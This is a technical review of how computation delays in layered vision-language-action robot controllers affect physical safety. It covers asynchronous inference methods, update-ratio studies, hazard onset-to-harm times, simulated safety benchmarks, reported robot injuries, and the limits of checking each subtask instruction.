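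This is good evidence that a robot can work smoothly with old information, but weaker evidence that it can react in time, because an Ethernet socket doesn't move. Tang and colleagues found that the original method also slows computation, raising the latency of π0.5 from 23 to 48 milliseconds on a data-center GPU and doubling the longest response time. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that a later version avoids this slowdown by simulating the delay during training, so that the network learns to continue from actions the robot has already committed to.

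VLASH, the method of Tang and colleagues, corrects the robot's position instead. When the computation starts, the software already knows which actions the robot will execute before the new chunk is ready. If the robot is in state $s_1$ and has two actions left, the software adds them up:

$$s_3 = s_1 + a_1 + a_2$$

The network then receives the current image and the future state $s_3$, and plans from where the arm will be. The developers found that existing models made too little use of the state for this to work. They therefore trained the network on the same image paired with several future states and the matching actions, so that it had to use the state to predict the right action.

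In simulated tasks such as throwing and catching, with a delay of four control steps, VLASH succeeded 81.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% for plain asynchronous execution. In a table tennis test with a human opponent, π0.5 returned 11 of 20 serves with VLASH and none with synchronous execution, plain asynchronous execution or real-time chunking. Plain asynchronous execution needs no more computation than VLASH, so its robot should have responded about as quickly. Its failure suggests that predicting where the arm would be mattered as much as speed.

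However, VLASH predicts only the robot's state and still relies on an old image. *FlashVLA* (2026) notes that the mismatch between them grows the further ahead the prediction goes. This may be tolerable for a ball in flight, because a network can learn how balls usually move. But a child's hand can change direction at any moment, and the robot's pending actions don't help predict its movement.

Lu and colleagues reduce the latency itself with a method called FASTER. Like GR00T N1.7, π0.5 refines a whole chunk over several rounds, typically ten, before the robot can execute the first action. Because the nearest actions are easier to predict than the distant ones, FASTER finishes the first action in a single round and sends it to the robot while the network continues to refine the others. For X-VLA, whose action module requires a lot of computation, the average response time on the RTX 4060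 fell from 600 to 229 milliseconds. For π0.5 it fell only from 470 to 372, because FASTER doesn't speed up the VLM, which has to finish before the first action. The faster sampling may make the movements slightly less accurate.

Other methods change when the network processes an image. *RAVEL* (2026) describes a system that keeps refining the actions still waiting for execution and accounts for the age of their source image. *React When You Need To* (2026) notes that existing asynchronous methods usually run the network continuously or at a fixed rate, whatever happens in the scene, and proposes letting events trigger it. This could shorten the wait for the next image, which was the largest item in the example above, but the trigger would have to detect the events that matter.

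### Training the fast layer to work with a slow one

In a robot with two layers, the lower layer regularly combines recent images with a command computed from older ones. If both layers always received the same image during training, this mismatch would first appear on the real robot. Figure therefore trained Helix with a time offset between the two layers' inputs, matching the difference in their latency on the robot.

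Zou, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous Fast-Slow Vision-Language-Action Policies for Whole-Body Robotic Manipulation*, give a formula for such an offset. Their slow layer runs one to three times a second and their fast layer 25 to 30 times. During training, the fast layer receives an image from a random moment after the slow layer's image, up to a maximum of:

$$\Delta t_{\max} \approx T_{\text{slow}} + \left\lfloor \frac{T_{\text{slow}}}{T_{\text{fast}}} \right\rfloor T_{\text{fast}}$$

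The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, so the result is close to twice the slow layer's refresh period. With three slow updates and 30 fast updates a second, the maximum is about 0.67 seconds. This matches the worst case of $2L$ for a network that starts each pass as soon as the last one ends.

The robot's main task was to pick up a cup, turn to a machine, scoop popcorn into the cup and put it on a table. The two-layer robot succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, and π0 succeeded in 17. The two-layer robot computed new chunks 32 times a second, compared with 12.5 for π0. The slow layer alone succeeded in only 11 of 20 trials, so the fast layer improved the success rate as well as the speed.

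Zou and colleagues also tried cases in which the cup had fallen over, was upside down or had disappeared. The robot was supposed to return to its starting position and wait, and it did so in 23 of 24 trials, compared with 22 for π0. This is closer to a safety test than most experiments of this type, but the results don't include how long either system took to react.

Yan and colleagues measured what happens without such training. On a set of long simulated tasks, the original UniVLA succeeded 92.0% of the time. When the action module reused old features from the understanding module, success fell to 85.2%. Adding a record of the last actions raised it to 86.4%, training with random delays of up to about a second raised it to 89.0%, and the two together raised it to 91.2%. On two real robots, the complete method succeeded 93.3% of the time and the original 78.3%, over 60 trials each.

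Training with delays thus recovers most of the performance lost to old features in ordinary tasks, but it can't supply information that the features lack. Yan and colleagues warn that when the scene changes quickly, old features "may still mislead the controller before the next refresh", and they have not tested the method on fast-moving tasks. These methods help the robot carry out an old instruction more accurately, but none of them updates the instruction.

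### Studies of the update ratio

The upper layer can run more slowly than the lower layer, but performance suffers if the gap is too large. Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *UniFS*, describe the choice of update rate as a "frequency dilemma", because infrequent updates leave the lower layer working with outdated context, while frequent ones mean that splitting the layers saves little computation.

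*LaST0* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ratios of fast steps to slow updates on ten simulated tasks. The robot succeeded 75% to 79% of the time with one to four fast steps per slow update, and 74% of the time with eight. Training on a mixture of ratios gave 82% success in a test with four fast steps per update, which was better than training on any single ratio. This fits the results on time offsets, since a network trained on context of different ages performs better when it later has to use old context. Without the slow layer's latent reasoning, success was only 68%, so even reasoning that was eight steps old was better than none.

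The slow part of *Video2Act* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a large video model. Jia and colleagues tried ratios of slow to fast passes from 1:1 to 1:16 and found the best balance of speed and success at 1:8. At that ratio, the system computes about six 64-action chunks a second, which they describe as control at about 380 hertz. New images still enter only six times a second, and eight fast passes take about 1.3 seconds, so the video features can be well over a second old.

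UniFS tolerated even larger gaps. It divides a single VLM into five groups of layers. During training, the fastest group updates at every step and the slowest at every sixteenth. Sun and colleagues then varied the intervals on simulated tasks without retraining the network. Performance barely changed until the slowest group updated 24 times less often than the fastest. Larger gaps reduced success and saved little more time.

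An early version of UniFS shows that it also matters which information is left old. When Sun and colleagues updated the deeper layers less often, average success dropped from 95.8% to 70.3%. The deeper layers changed fastest because they were closest to the action output. Reversing the order in which the layers connect to the action module brought success back up to 94.3%, and additional training signals raised it to 98.3%.

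These studies suggest that an upper layer can run many times more slowly than the lower layer without much effect on the task. But the same ratio can mean different delays, because eight steps may last a fraction of a second on one robot and more than a second on another. The simulated tasks are also forgiving, because most objects stay still until the robot touches them. Tang and colleagues say this about LIBERO, the set of simulated tabletop tasks that Sun and colleagues used. An upper layer running at a ratio of 1:24 may be fast enough for putting a bowl on a plate but far too slow if a person walks up to the table.

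### When delay meets an unfamiliar view

Most of these experiments measure whether the robot completes its task. Liu and Thapa Magar measured whether it did damage, and they varied the delay together with the camera's position. They ran 4,000 simulated episodes with π0.5 on ten LIBERO tasks. In each task, the robot had to pick up a black bowl and place it on a plate. The tasks differed in where the bowl started, such as on a stove or in a drawer.

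They rotated the main camera around the table by 0, 30, 45 or 60 degrees and left the wrist camera as it was. They also delayed the network's output by 0, 50, 100, 200 or 400 milliseconds. Each of the 20 combinations used the same 200 episodes, with the same starting positions and the same random numbers inside the network, so differences between the combinations come from the camera angle and the delay.

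An episode counted as a safety violation if the robot did either of two things:

- It moved an object that was not part of the task by more than 2 centimeters.
- It pressed on such an object, a fixture or the table with a force of more than 150 newtons, roughly the weight of 15 kilograms.

Objects that held up the bowl or plate at the start did not count. Liu and Thapa Magar set both limits before the main experiment. The force limit is 1.5 times the largest force they had seen in normal runs.

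The simulator pauses while the network computes, so a real delay would have had no effect. The researchers instead gave the network old observations. The simulated robot took 20 steps a second, so for a delay of 400 milliseconds, each chunk came from an observation eight steps old. The robot took a new observation every half second in all conditions, so $T$ stayed at 0.5 seconds and only $L$ changed. When the robot executed an action, the observation behind it was 0 to 450 milliseconds old without a delay and 400 to 850 milliseconds old with the longest delay.

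The table shows the percentage of episodes with a violation.

| Camera rotation | No delay | 50 ms | 100 ms | 200 ms | 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 30° | 7.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 17.5 |
| 45° | 6.0 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 35.5 |
| 60° | 21.5 | 23.0 | 28.5 | 37.5 | 58.5 |

In the familiar view, a delay of 400 milliseconds raised the violation rate by 3.5 percentage points. With the camera rotated by 60 degrees, the same delay raised it by 37 points. To measure how much worse the combination is than its parts, Liu and Thapa Magar calculate an interaction:

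$$I = R_{\text{both}} - R_{\text{camera}} - R_{\text{delay}} + R_{\text{neither}}$$

The $R$ terms are the violation rates with both changes, with only the rotated camera, with only the delay, and with neither. If the two effects added up, $I$ would be zero. For a 60-degree rotation and a 400-millisecond delay, $I$ is 58.5 − 21.5 − 8.0 + 4.5 = 33.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 25 to 43. It was positive in all ten tasks, ranging from 5 to 70 points. A developer who tested the camera and the delay separately would have missed more than half of the violations in the combined condition.

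Liu and Thapa Magar explain this with a safety margin. Suppose another bowl stands 5 centimeters from the path of the arm. If the rotated camera shifts the path by 3 centimeters and the delay shifts it by another 3, the arm hits the bowl only when both are present. In a similar episode from their experiments, the robot succeeded safely with either the delay or the rotated camera. With both, it swept across the table, pushed a bowl that wasn't part of the task 19 centimeters, and pressed on the table with 201 newtons.

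The delay also made some failures more harmful. At 60 degrees, the longest delay cut task success from 57.5% to 6% and raised the share of failed episodes with a violation from 44% to 62%. That share also rose at 45 degrees but fell at 30. Successful episodes rarely included a violation in any condition.

The researchers measured how much successive chunks disagreed about the same future steps, as a possible warning sign for such cases. The disagreement grew as the camera moved further from its usual position, but for a given camera position it did not predict which episodes a delay would make dangerous.

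The experiment tested one model on one set of tasks with one pair of disturbances. It ran in simulation with no people present, and the emulated delay stayed constant within each condition, whereas real computers also produce irregular delays and occasional long pauses. A 60-degree rotation is a severe change for a model whose final training used a fixed camera. At 30 degrees, the interaction with a 400-millisecond delay was only 6.5 points and not clearly different from zero.

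The robot also used plain asynchronous execution, without real-time chunking or VLASH. Liu and Thapa Magar expect these methods to reduce the interaction but probably not to remove it, and they have not yet tested this. The shorter delays are still a concern because, at 60 degrees, 200 milliseconds was enough for an interaction of 16.5 points. π0.5 took slightly longer than that to compute a chunk on Liu and Thapa Magar's own graphics card.

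## Hazards that begin and end within one subtask

Whether a robot's refresh period is short enough depends on how fast the hazards around it develop. A delay of 0.4 seconds matters a lot if a bowl is already slipping out of the gripper, but hardly at all if the nearest danger is minutes away.

### How much time a hazard leaves

The onset-to-harm time, $H$, is the time from the first observable sign of a hazard to the harm. For a slipping bowl, $H$ runs from the bowl's first movement against the fingers to the moment it lands on the floor or someone's foot.

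Onset-to-harm time closely resembles process safety time, a term from functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with equipment that has to work correctly to keep a machine safe. The standard IEC 61508 defines process safety time as the period from a failure that could lead to a hazardous event to the moment by which a protective action must be complete. Onset-to-harm time can begin without a failure, as when a child walks up to a robot, and it runs until the harm occurs, which can be well after the last moment at which action still helps.

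To measure $H$, an engineer has to decide what counts as a first sign. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 66 simulated scenarios, sets a warning limit and a violation limit for each hazard. For example, the distance to a hot pan first falls below the warning limit and then below the violation limit. The time between the two crossings is a practical estimate of $H$. The benchmark also records how long the robot spends beyond the warning limit, which distinguishes a brief crossing from a long stretch of risky movement.

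A protection works only if the robot can respond and complete the protective movement within the available time:

$$t_{\text{response}} + t_{\text{movement}} \le H$$

With refresh period $T$ and latency $L$, a layer's wait is spread evenly between $L$ and $T + L$, so the chance that an output reflecting the event is ready before the harm is:

$$P = \frac{H - L}{T}$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The table applies this to a layer with a 0.1-second refresh and a latency of 0.1 seconds, and to one with a 1-second refresh and a latency of 0.3 seconds. The distances, speeds and masses are illustrative.

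| Hazard | Assumptions | Onset-to-harm time | Output in time, 0.1 s refresh | Output in time, 1 s refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard contact | 0.5 kg hits a surface with a stiffness of 75 N/mm | 0.004 s | 0% | 0% |
| Blade breaks through | 30 N push, 3 kg of moving arm, 3 cm of travel | 0.08 s | 0% | 0% |
| Gripper closes on a finger | 3 cm gap, closing at 10 cm/s | 0.3 s | 100% | 0% |
| Hand enters the workspace | 0.5 m at 1.6 m/s | 0.31 s | 100% | 1% |
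| Object falls | 0.9 m, about the height of a kitchen counter | 0.43 s | 100% | 13% |
| Mug runs over | 1 cm of room left, 50 ml/s | 0.77 s | 100% | 47% |
| Humanoid falls over | 2-degree lean, center of mass 0.9 m up | 1.4 s | 100% | 100% |
| Oil overheats on a stove | 200 g of oil in a 1 kg steel pan | About 5 min | 100% | 100% |

These percentages are upper limits on protection, because the output may be wrong, the lower layer may still be executing an old action chunk, and the arm needs time to brake.

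### From milliseconds to minutes

Hard contact is the fastest hazard in the table. If a mass $m$ hits a surface that behaves like a spring with stiffness $k$, the force peaks after:

$$t_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{\frac{m}{k}}$$

At an impact speed of 0.5 meters per second, the values in the table give a peak force of about 100 newtons after 4 milliseconds. That is less time than even Helix's lower layer needs for one step, which takes 5 milliseconds at 200 steps per second.

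Simulations show the same pattern. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined when robots broke safety limits in 22,500 simulated episodes. When a contact force went above 200 newtons, it typically stayed there for 50 milliseconds in one set of tasks and 200 milliseconds in another. The force rose with little warning. But a camera might have shown the arm heading for the cupboard door a second earlier, so the same collision can have an onset-to-harm time of milliseconds for a force sensor and a second or more for a camera.

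In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn that a correct safety decision can become useless if it takes too long to compute. They also point out that physical harm may be irreversible.

A similar problem arises when a robot arm pushes a knife against a vegetable's tough skin and the skin suddenly gives way. If the arm pushes with 30 newtons and the moving mass is 3 kilograms, the blade accelerates at 10 meters per second squared and travels 3 centimeters in 0.08 seconds, perhaps into the fingers holding the vegetable. The resistance before the break is a more useful sign than the jump because it can last much longer.

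A gripper closing on a finger leaves a little more time before contact, but the harm can continue afterward. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, generally permits twice as much force in a brief impact as in a contact that clamps the body. Stopping the motors doesn't necessarily help, since a gripper that stops in place keeps the finger trapped until the robot opens it.

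For a hand entering the workspace, the table uses 1.6 meters per second, the walking speed assumed in the machine safety standard ISO 13855. If the robot's own hand moves toward the person at 0.5 meters per second, they close the half-meter gap in 0.24 seconds instead of 0.31. A camera that shows the person from 3 meters away gives the robot up to 1.9 seconds to react, so a wider field of view can help more than a faster network.

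A falling object takes:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}}$$

An object dropped from a height of 0.9 meters lands in 0.43 seconds. Few robots could catch it in that time, so the best chance to prevent the fall is before the object leaves the fingers. Fan and colleagues count a downward movement of 2 centimeters in the gripper as a slip. An object in free fall covers that distance in 0.06 seconds, but one that slides slowly can leave the robot time to tighten its grip. In one of their trials with a real robot, a box of butter was turning in the fingers more than eight seconds before it reached its destination.

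Pouring is even slower. In a mug 7 centimeters wide, the last centimeter holds about 38 milliliters, which takes 0.77 seconds to fill at 50 milliliters per second. At one image a second, as in Google's streaming interface for Gemini Robotics, 50 milliliters flow between images, so the mug can go from a centimeter below the rim to overflowing before the next image arrives. But the whole pour may take six seconds and the level rises steadily, so even a slow model could predict when to stop.

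The humanoid shows how misleading the time of the harm can be. A robot balanced on its feet behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum, and a small lean grows at a rate set by:

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{h}{g}}$$

For a robot with its center of mass 0.9 meters up, $\tau$ is 0.3 seconds. If the robot starts with a 2-degree lean and does nothing, it reaches the floor in about 1.4 seconds. With feet that extend 10 centimeters in front of its ankles, it can recover without taking a step only during about the first 0.35 seconds. If the robot received a new sentence every second, the chance of one being ready by then would be about 5%, not the 100% in the table. A sentence would also be a poor way to correct balance.

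A pan left on a lit stove is at the other extreme. If the pan and oil absorb a kilowatt of heat, they reach 350°C in about five minutes, and cooking oil can catch fire without a flame at close to that temperature. A model that checks once a second could check the stove 300 times in that period. But nothing prompts it to do so, because the subtask "put the pan on the stove" ended successfully minutes earlier and the robot is now folding towels in another room. Keeping track of the lit stove would help with this in a way that a faster refresh wouldn't.

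Some hazards start quickly but do not end quickly. In Fan and colleagues' episodes where a robot tilted a held object by more than 15 degrees, the longest tilt typically lasted 1.2 seconds in one set of tasks and 2.9 seconds in the other. A layer that refreshes every second could well detect and correct such a tilt, but if the object were a bowl of soup, some would already have spilled.

### Three causes of danger

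Speed alone doesn't determine which protection could help. A hazard can arise within a subtask for three reasons:

- **The world changed after the instruction.** "Pick up the bowl" was safe when the upper layer produced it, but then a child put a hand in the bowl.
- **The robot carried out a harmless instruction dangerously.** There is nothing wrong with "put the bottle on the shelf", but the arm slams the bottle into the shelf.
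- **The danger was visible at the start, but the robot missed it.** A bottle stands on top of a coffee can, and the robot pulls the can out from under it.

With the child, $H$ starts when the hand becomes visible, so both layers' response times matter. With the bottle and the shelf, the upper layer would send the same correct sentence even if it updated a hundred times a second, so the protection has to come from whatever determines the path and the force.

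The coffee can example allows more time than either of the others. If the arm needs two seconds to reach the can, the onset-to-harm time is at least two seconds. The upper layer could also have checked the scene before the robot moved, so a failure here is mainly one of recognition rather than speed.

Some accidents fit more than one of these descriptions. Suppose a robot is told to "hand the tea to the guest" and a child runs toward the cup from a doorway 3 meters away at 1.6 meters per second, arriving in 1.9 seconds. If the child came through the doorway just after the upper layer's image was taken, the world changed after the instruction, but if the image shows the child already standing there, the robot missed a visible danger. A tenth of a second's difference in when the camera took the image can therefore change how the same accident is classified.

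The response can also be dangerous in itself. When the robot brakes at a deceleration $a$, the surface of the tea tilts by an angle $\theta$:

$$\tan\theta = \frac{a}{g}$$

At a deceleration of 2 meters per second squared, the surface of the tea tilts about 11.5 degrees. In a mug 7 centimeters wide, the tea rises about 0.7 centimeters at one side, and sloshing can take it higher. If the mug is filled to within half a centimeter of the rim, an emergency stop spills hot tea just as the child arrives. Lifting the mug gently out of reach would probably be better, unless the guest has already taken hold of it.

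Choosing between these responses takes the kind of understanding that designers put in the upper layer. But in the earlier kitchen example, changing the sentence took up to 2.15 seconds to stop the robot's hand, and here the child needs only 1.9 seconds. The robot would have to prepare before it picks up the tea, for instance with a rule to carry hot drinks high and slowly whenever a child is in the house.

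### How often robots succeed unsafely

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESTAGE*, built a benchmark that records when in a task the robot becomes unsafe. It has 97 simulated tasks in three groups:

- **Before the task:** 27 tasks start with a hazard that the robot has to remove before it moves the target object, such as the bottle on the coffee can.
- **During the task:** 40 tasks require a safe path, such as carrying a dumbbell well clear of a pair of glasses.
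- **After the task:** 30 tasks can end in a dangerous arrangement, such as a bottle too close to the edge of a shelf.

For the first group, the rule concerns the order of events. The robot violates it if it starts to move the target before making the arrangement safe:

$$t_{\text{commit}} < t_{\text{resolve}}$$

Reaching for or touching the coffee can doesn't count unless the bottle becomes unstable. In the second group, the software monitors contact, clearance and the movement of other objects throughout the task. In the third, the robot holds still for five seconds after apparent success while the simulation continues, so that a badly placed object has time to roll or fall.

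When one mistake has several consequences, the benchmark counts only the earliest stage at which safety should have changed the robot's behavior. This rule would assign the tea accident to the start of the task if the child was already in the doorway.

Luo and colleagues tested the models π0.5, GR00T N1.7, DreamZero and Cosmos3 Nano Policy without training them on the benchmark. DreamZero and Cosmos3 also predict how the scene will change. Each model attempted each task 30 times. The table shows the combined results for ordinary instructions.

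| When the hazard arises | Attempts that succeeded | Attempts that succeeded safely | Share of successes that were unsafe | Attempts with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30.5% | 3.8% | 87% | 91.8% |
| During | 34.8% | 17.1% | 51% | 67.9% |
| After | 35.2% | 5.6% | 84% | 52.1% |
| All tasks | 33.7% | 9.8% | 71% | 69.7% |

The models did worst in the first group, where they had the most time. The hazard was in view from the start and nothing moved until the robot did, yet the robots broke the safety rule in more than nine out of ten attempts. Faster updates would probably not have prevented many of these violations.

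Warning the models about the danger didn't help much either. A general request to work safely raised the share of attempts that succeeded safely from 9.8% to 10.1%. When Luo and colleagues described the specific hazard, for example by telling the robot not to move the can until it had moved the bottle, that share fell to 5.9%. Fewer violations occurred after the task, but violations during it rose from 67.9% to 77.9%. A correct warning in the lower layer's instructions therefore doesn't guarantee a safer movement, perhaps because the longer and less familiar instructions confused the models.

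These percentages don't estimate how often a household robot would cause an accident, because every task in the benchmark offers a direct but unsafe way to succeed, and many household tasks don't. A model can also have a low violation rate because it fails at the task. GR00T N1.7 had the fewest violations after the task, perhaps because it rarely got as far as placing the object.

SafeVLA-Bench is a useful complement because it measures safety on tasks that other researchers had designed to test ability. Fan and colleagues left the tasks unchanged and scored the recorded movements afterward. They used up to eight safety rules per task, with limits that included:

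- a contact force of 200 newtons
- a movement of 5 millimeters by an object that isn't part of the task
- a tilt of 15 degrees while carrying an object
- a downward slip of 2 centimeters in the gripper

They dropped a rule if the task required the robot to break it. For example, a robot has to tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

The test covered 24 models. On LIBERO's tabletop tasks, fifteen models succeeded in more than 90% of attempts but broke a rule in 18% to 28% of all attempts. On RoboCasa-365, a collection of kitchen tasks, each model broke a rule in 38% to 56% of its successful attempts. The most capable model there, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, succeeded in 81.9% of attempts but ranked sixth of nine on safety.

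The rates depend heavily on the limits. When Fan and colleagues raised the force limit to 500 newtons, the average share of successes that broke a rule fell from 19.6% to 10.5% on LIBERO and from 45.9% to 25.5% on RoboCasa-365. When they lowered it to 100 newtons, the shares rose to 37.2% and 71.1%. Violations also seem more likely in some tasks. In one that involved moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every success by every model broke a rule, which may reflect a problem with the task or the rule as much as with the models.

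Some violations are brief force spikes, but many last long enough to detect. Counting a force violation only if the force stayed above 200 newtons for at least two control steps (100 milliseconds) eliminated 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% of those on RoboCasa-365. Even under this stricter rule, the fifteen best LIBERO models were unsafe in 10% to 22% of attempts.

Most of these robots were never trained to avoid such violations. The usual training rewards copying a movement or reaching a goal, regardless of what happens along the way. Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 on pairs of successful attempts, one safe and one unsafe, to prefer the safe one. On a set of bowl-and-plate tasks, the model's share of safe attempts rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%, and its success rate barely fell. The test used the same ten tasks as the training, but with new starting positions. The upper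 layer did not have to run faster, which suggests that much of the dangerous execution is a training problem.

Neither SafeStage nor SafeVLA-Bench includes people, so they provide little evidence about a child who reaches in after the robot has started. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this case, with 75 tasks in five groups of 15. Four groups test physical safety and include moving obstacles and simulated human hands holding objects. The fifth tests whether a model refuses a dangerous request.

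Cui and colleagues first trained eight models on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. In the tests, any safety violation ended the attempt and counted as a failure. π0.5, the most successful model overall, succeeded in 58.0% of attempts with stationary obstacles on the table and 62.7% with moving ones. With a human hand in the way, it succeeded in 55.3% of attempts when the hand stayed still and 58.7% when it moved.

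The tests don't establish that π0.5 copes with moving hands as well as with stationary ones. The moving and stationary tests used different tasks, and the moving obstacles followed programmed lines or circles. The training data included tasks of this kind. A child's hand doesn't follow a repeating path, and even its first unexpected movement may be dangerous.

Many failures in LIBERO-Safety involved no collision. In tests with unfamiliar hands and objects, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of attempts and collided in 10.0%, so it failed without a collision in about 39%. Robots often stopped, moved back and forth until time ran out, or picked up the wrong object. A planner with exact information about the scene succeeded in 87% of attempts and never collided, so most of the tasks were possible. Freezing is usually better for a person nearby than hitting them, but a success rate alone counts both as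 failures.

### What simulation leaves out

The moving hand in LIBERO-Safety is the closest of these tests to a hazard that begins and ends within one subtask, but Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't fully capture the delays of real hardware. If a simulator pauses for the 0.3 seconds the network takes to compute, the hand doesn't move during that time, whereas in a real kitchen a hand moving at 1.6 meters per second would travel 48 centimeters. A robot running the same network can therefore avoid the hand in simulation but hit it in reality.

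Fan and colleagues warn that their simulator calculates contact only once per step, which smooths out short impacts and makes the size of the peaks depend partly on the software. This can distort a peak that lasts 4 milliseconds. Luo and colleagues say the things their simulator doesn't fully capture include sensor noise, inaccurate motors, and deformation and damage to real materials.

Fan and colleagues also ran a small test on a real, low-cost robot arm. The arm had to put four packaged foods in a box, with ten attempts per food. Four of the 26 successes were unsafe by the team's rules. In all four, the package slipped or fell too early but still ended up in the box. One researcher judged each attempt from video, and the arm had no calibrated force sensor, so the test could not count contact violations. The test shows that unsafe successes also happen on real hardware, but 26 successes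 are too few to estimate their rate reliably.

### Injuries and near misses

In 2026, a Unitree G1 humanoid kicked a child in the stomach during a public show in China's Xinjiang region. The child doubled over and fell but was not seriously hurt (Prada, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*). Lim (2026, *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*) reports that the boy leaned in close while the robot was doing a spinning kick. Such shows normally use programmed moves.

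The boy approached after the robot had started moving, though the crowd around it was already a sign of danger. A spinning kick probably takes about a second or less, so an upper layer that refreshes once a second might not have produced a new output between the boy's approach and the impact. According to Prada, engineers said the robot was working "as intended". If so, there was plainly a hazard but no failure from which to measure process safety time.

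Lim reports that the G1's kick had a force of about 100 newtons, half of SafeVLA-Bench's limit for contact with furniture and other objects. The figure may be unreliable, since Prada quotes a similar number, over 100 newton-meters, for the torque of the robot's joints. Even so, a limit chosen for scenes without people can be far too high for a child. Lim also reports that a G1 injured another child in March, when it swung its arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi Province.

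Humanoids have also lost their balance in public. In October 2026, Unitree's new H2-X stumbled during a kung fu demonstration in Hangzhou and lost part of a leg after a failed side flip, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). Two months earlier, a robot training for a competition in China hit a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks (Landymore, *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*, 2026). A bystander's safety in such a fall depends mostly on distance, because the G1 weighs about 32 kilograms and nobody can count on moving out of its way in the second or so before it lands.

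Industrial robots have a longer record of injuries. On February 5, 2019, an employee troubleshooting a laser entered a machine and closed its interlocked door. A robotic arm then struck the employee and ruptured their intestines, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, which relies on a US workplace safety record. An interlock normally lets a machine run only while its door is closed, on the assumption that people are outside. Anyone inside the closed machine is in danger before the arm moves, but a door switch can't detect them, however often the controller reads it.

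None of these accounts attributes an accident to a vision-language model's choice of subtask. They establish that robots can injure people within a single movement, but can't show how often a language-directed robot would do so or whether a better instruction would have arrived in time.

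## Whether a check on the subtask sentence can prevent them

One safeguard is to check each subtask sentence before the lower layer carries it out. A separate model, or the upper layer itself, receives the sentence and the current images and decides whether the robot may go ahead. If the sentence is "pick up the blue bowl" and a child has a hand in the bowl, the check should reject it.

*Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, groups robot monitors by whether they work before, during or after an action. LEASH, a trained checker, can reject an unsafe action beforehand and make the robot plan again. DoReMi uses a VLM to monitor the action as it happens and can stop it. A check on the subtask sentence works beforehand, like LEASH, and can run again during the subtask only when the upper layer refreshes.

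### The argument

The case against relying on such a check has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The check uses only the subtask sentence and the images available at a refresh.
2. The next check comes one refresh period later.
3. Some hazards arise and cause harm between two checks.
4. Therefore, even a perfectly accurate check cannot react to those hazards.

Even if the check is always right and takes no time, its chance of reacting in time is $H/T$, the onset-to-harm time divided by the refresh period, up to a maximum of 1. A more accurate model wouldn't raise this chance. A hand that enters the workspace half a meter from the gripper leaves about 0.31 seconds before harm, so a check that runs once per second can react in time in 31% of cases, and one that runs every four seconds in only 8%.

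It follows from the first premise that the same sentence and images produce the same verdict, whether the arm then sets a bottle down gently or slams it into the shelf. Lyu and colleagues similarly argue that testing must treat safety as a property of the whole process, not just of its endpoints. A developer could give the check the arm's planned path, but it would then be checking the movement rather than the sentence.

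The third premise is certainly true of some hazards, since a dropped bowl lands in less than half a second. It is much less clear how often such hazards occur around household robots, and the accident reports so far are inconclusive.

This conclusion applies only to reacting to a hazard. A check can still prevent an accident in other ways, such as by rejecting a risky subtask before the robot moves. A developer could also shorten the refresh period or let events trigger an extra check.

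### Dangers that the robot can foresee

When the danger lies in the request itself, timing hardly matters and one check is enough. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for approving robots for particular jobs, gives the example of a care home resident who tells a robot, "Give me my insulin." The robot should decline and call the nursing staff, and that answer would be the same a second later.

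A check can also work well if the hazard is in view before the robot moves. If a bottle is standing on a coffee can, the check can reject "pick up the coffee can" and have the upper layer send "move the bottle to the table" first. Robots did worst at this kind of task in the SafeStage tests, so a good check could help most here. Adding a warning to the lower layer's instructions didn't help in those tests, but two short instructions in the right order may be easier to follow than one long instruction that includes a warning.

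The check still has to recognize the danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., 2025) tests this with ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark that draws on injury reports from the emergency departments of about 100 US hospitals. In its 319 written scenarios, a model has to choose the most likely injury from four options. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 chose correctly 92.3% of the time on average. The best model scored only 74% when asked whether a proposed action would remove, reduce, increase or not affect the danger. The lower score is more relevant here because a check on a subtask sentence has to judge the action as well as the scene.

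Another part of the benchmark pairs 164 images with rules about the robot's body or task, such as the weight it can lift or the shape of its gripper. The model has to point to the objects it is allowed to handle, and a single point on a forbidden object counts as a violation. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%, and rules about grippers caused the most errors. A model might therefore recognize that a pan is hot but approve a grip that lets the pan rotate and spill.

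Smaller models, which are easier to run inside a robot, generally did worse. For example, GPT-5 mini scored 20% lower than GPT-5 at naming the most likely injury. Longer reasoning reduced violations of the image rules, especially for smaller models, although the GPT models didn't improve steadily from medium to high effort.

Longer reasoning may not always be necessary. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini Robotics model on just 200 examples to list the objects in the image, mark each as allowed or forbidden, and then answer. After training, it broke fewer rules than any of the other models, with reasoning half as long as before.

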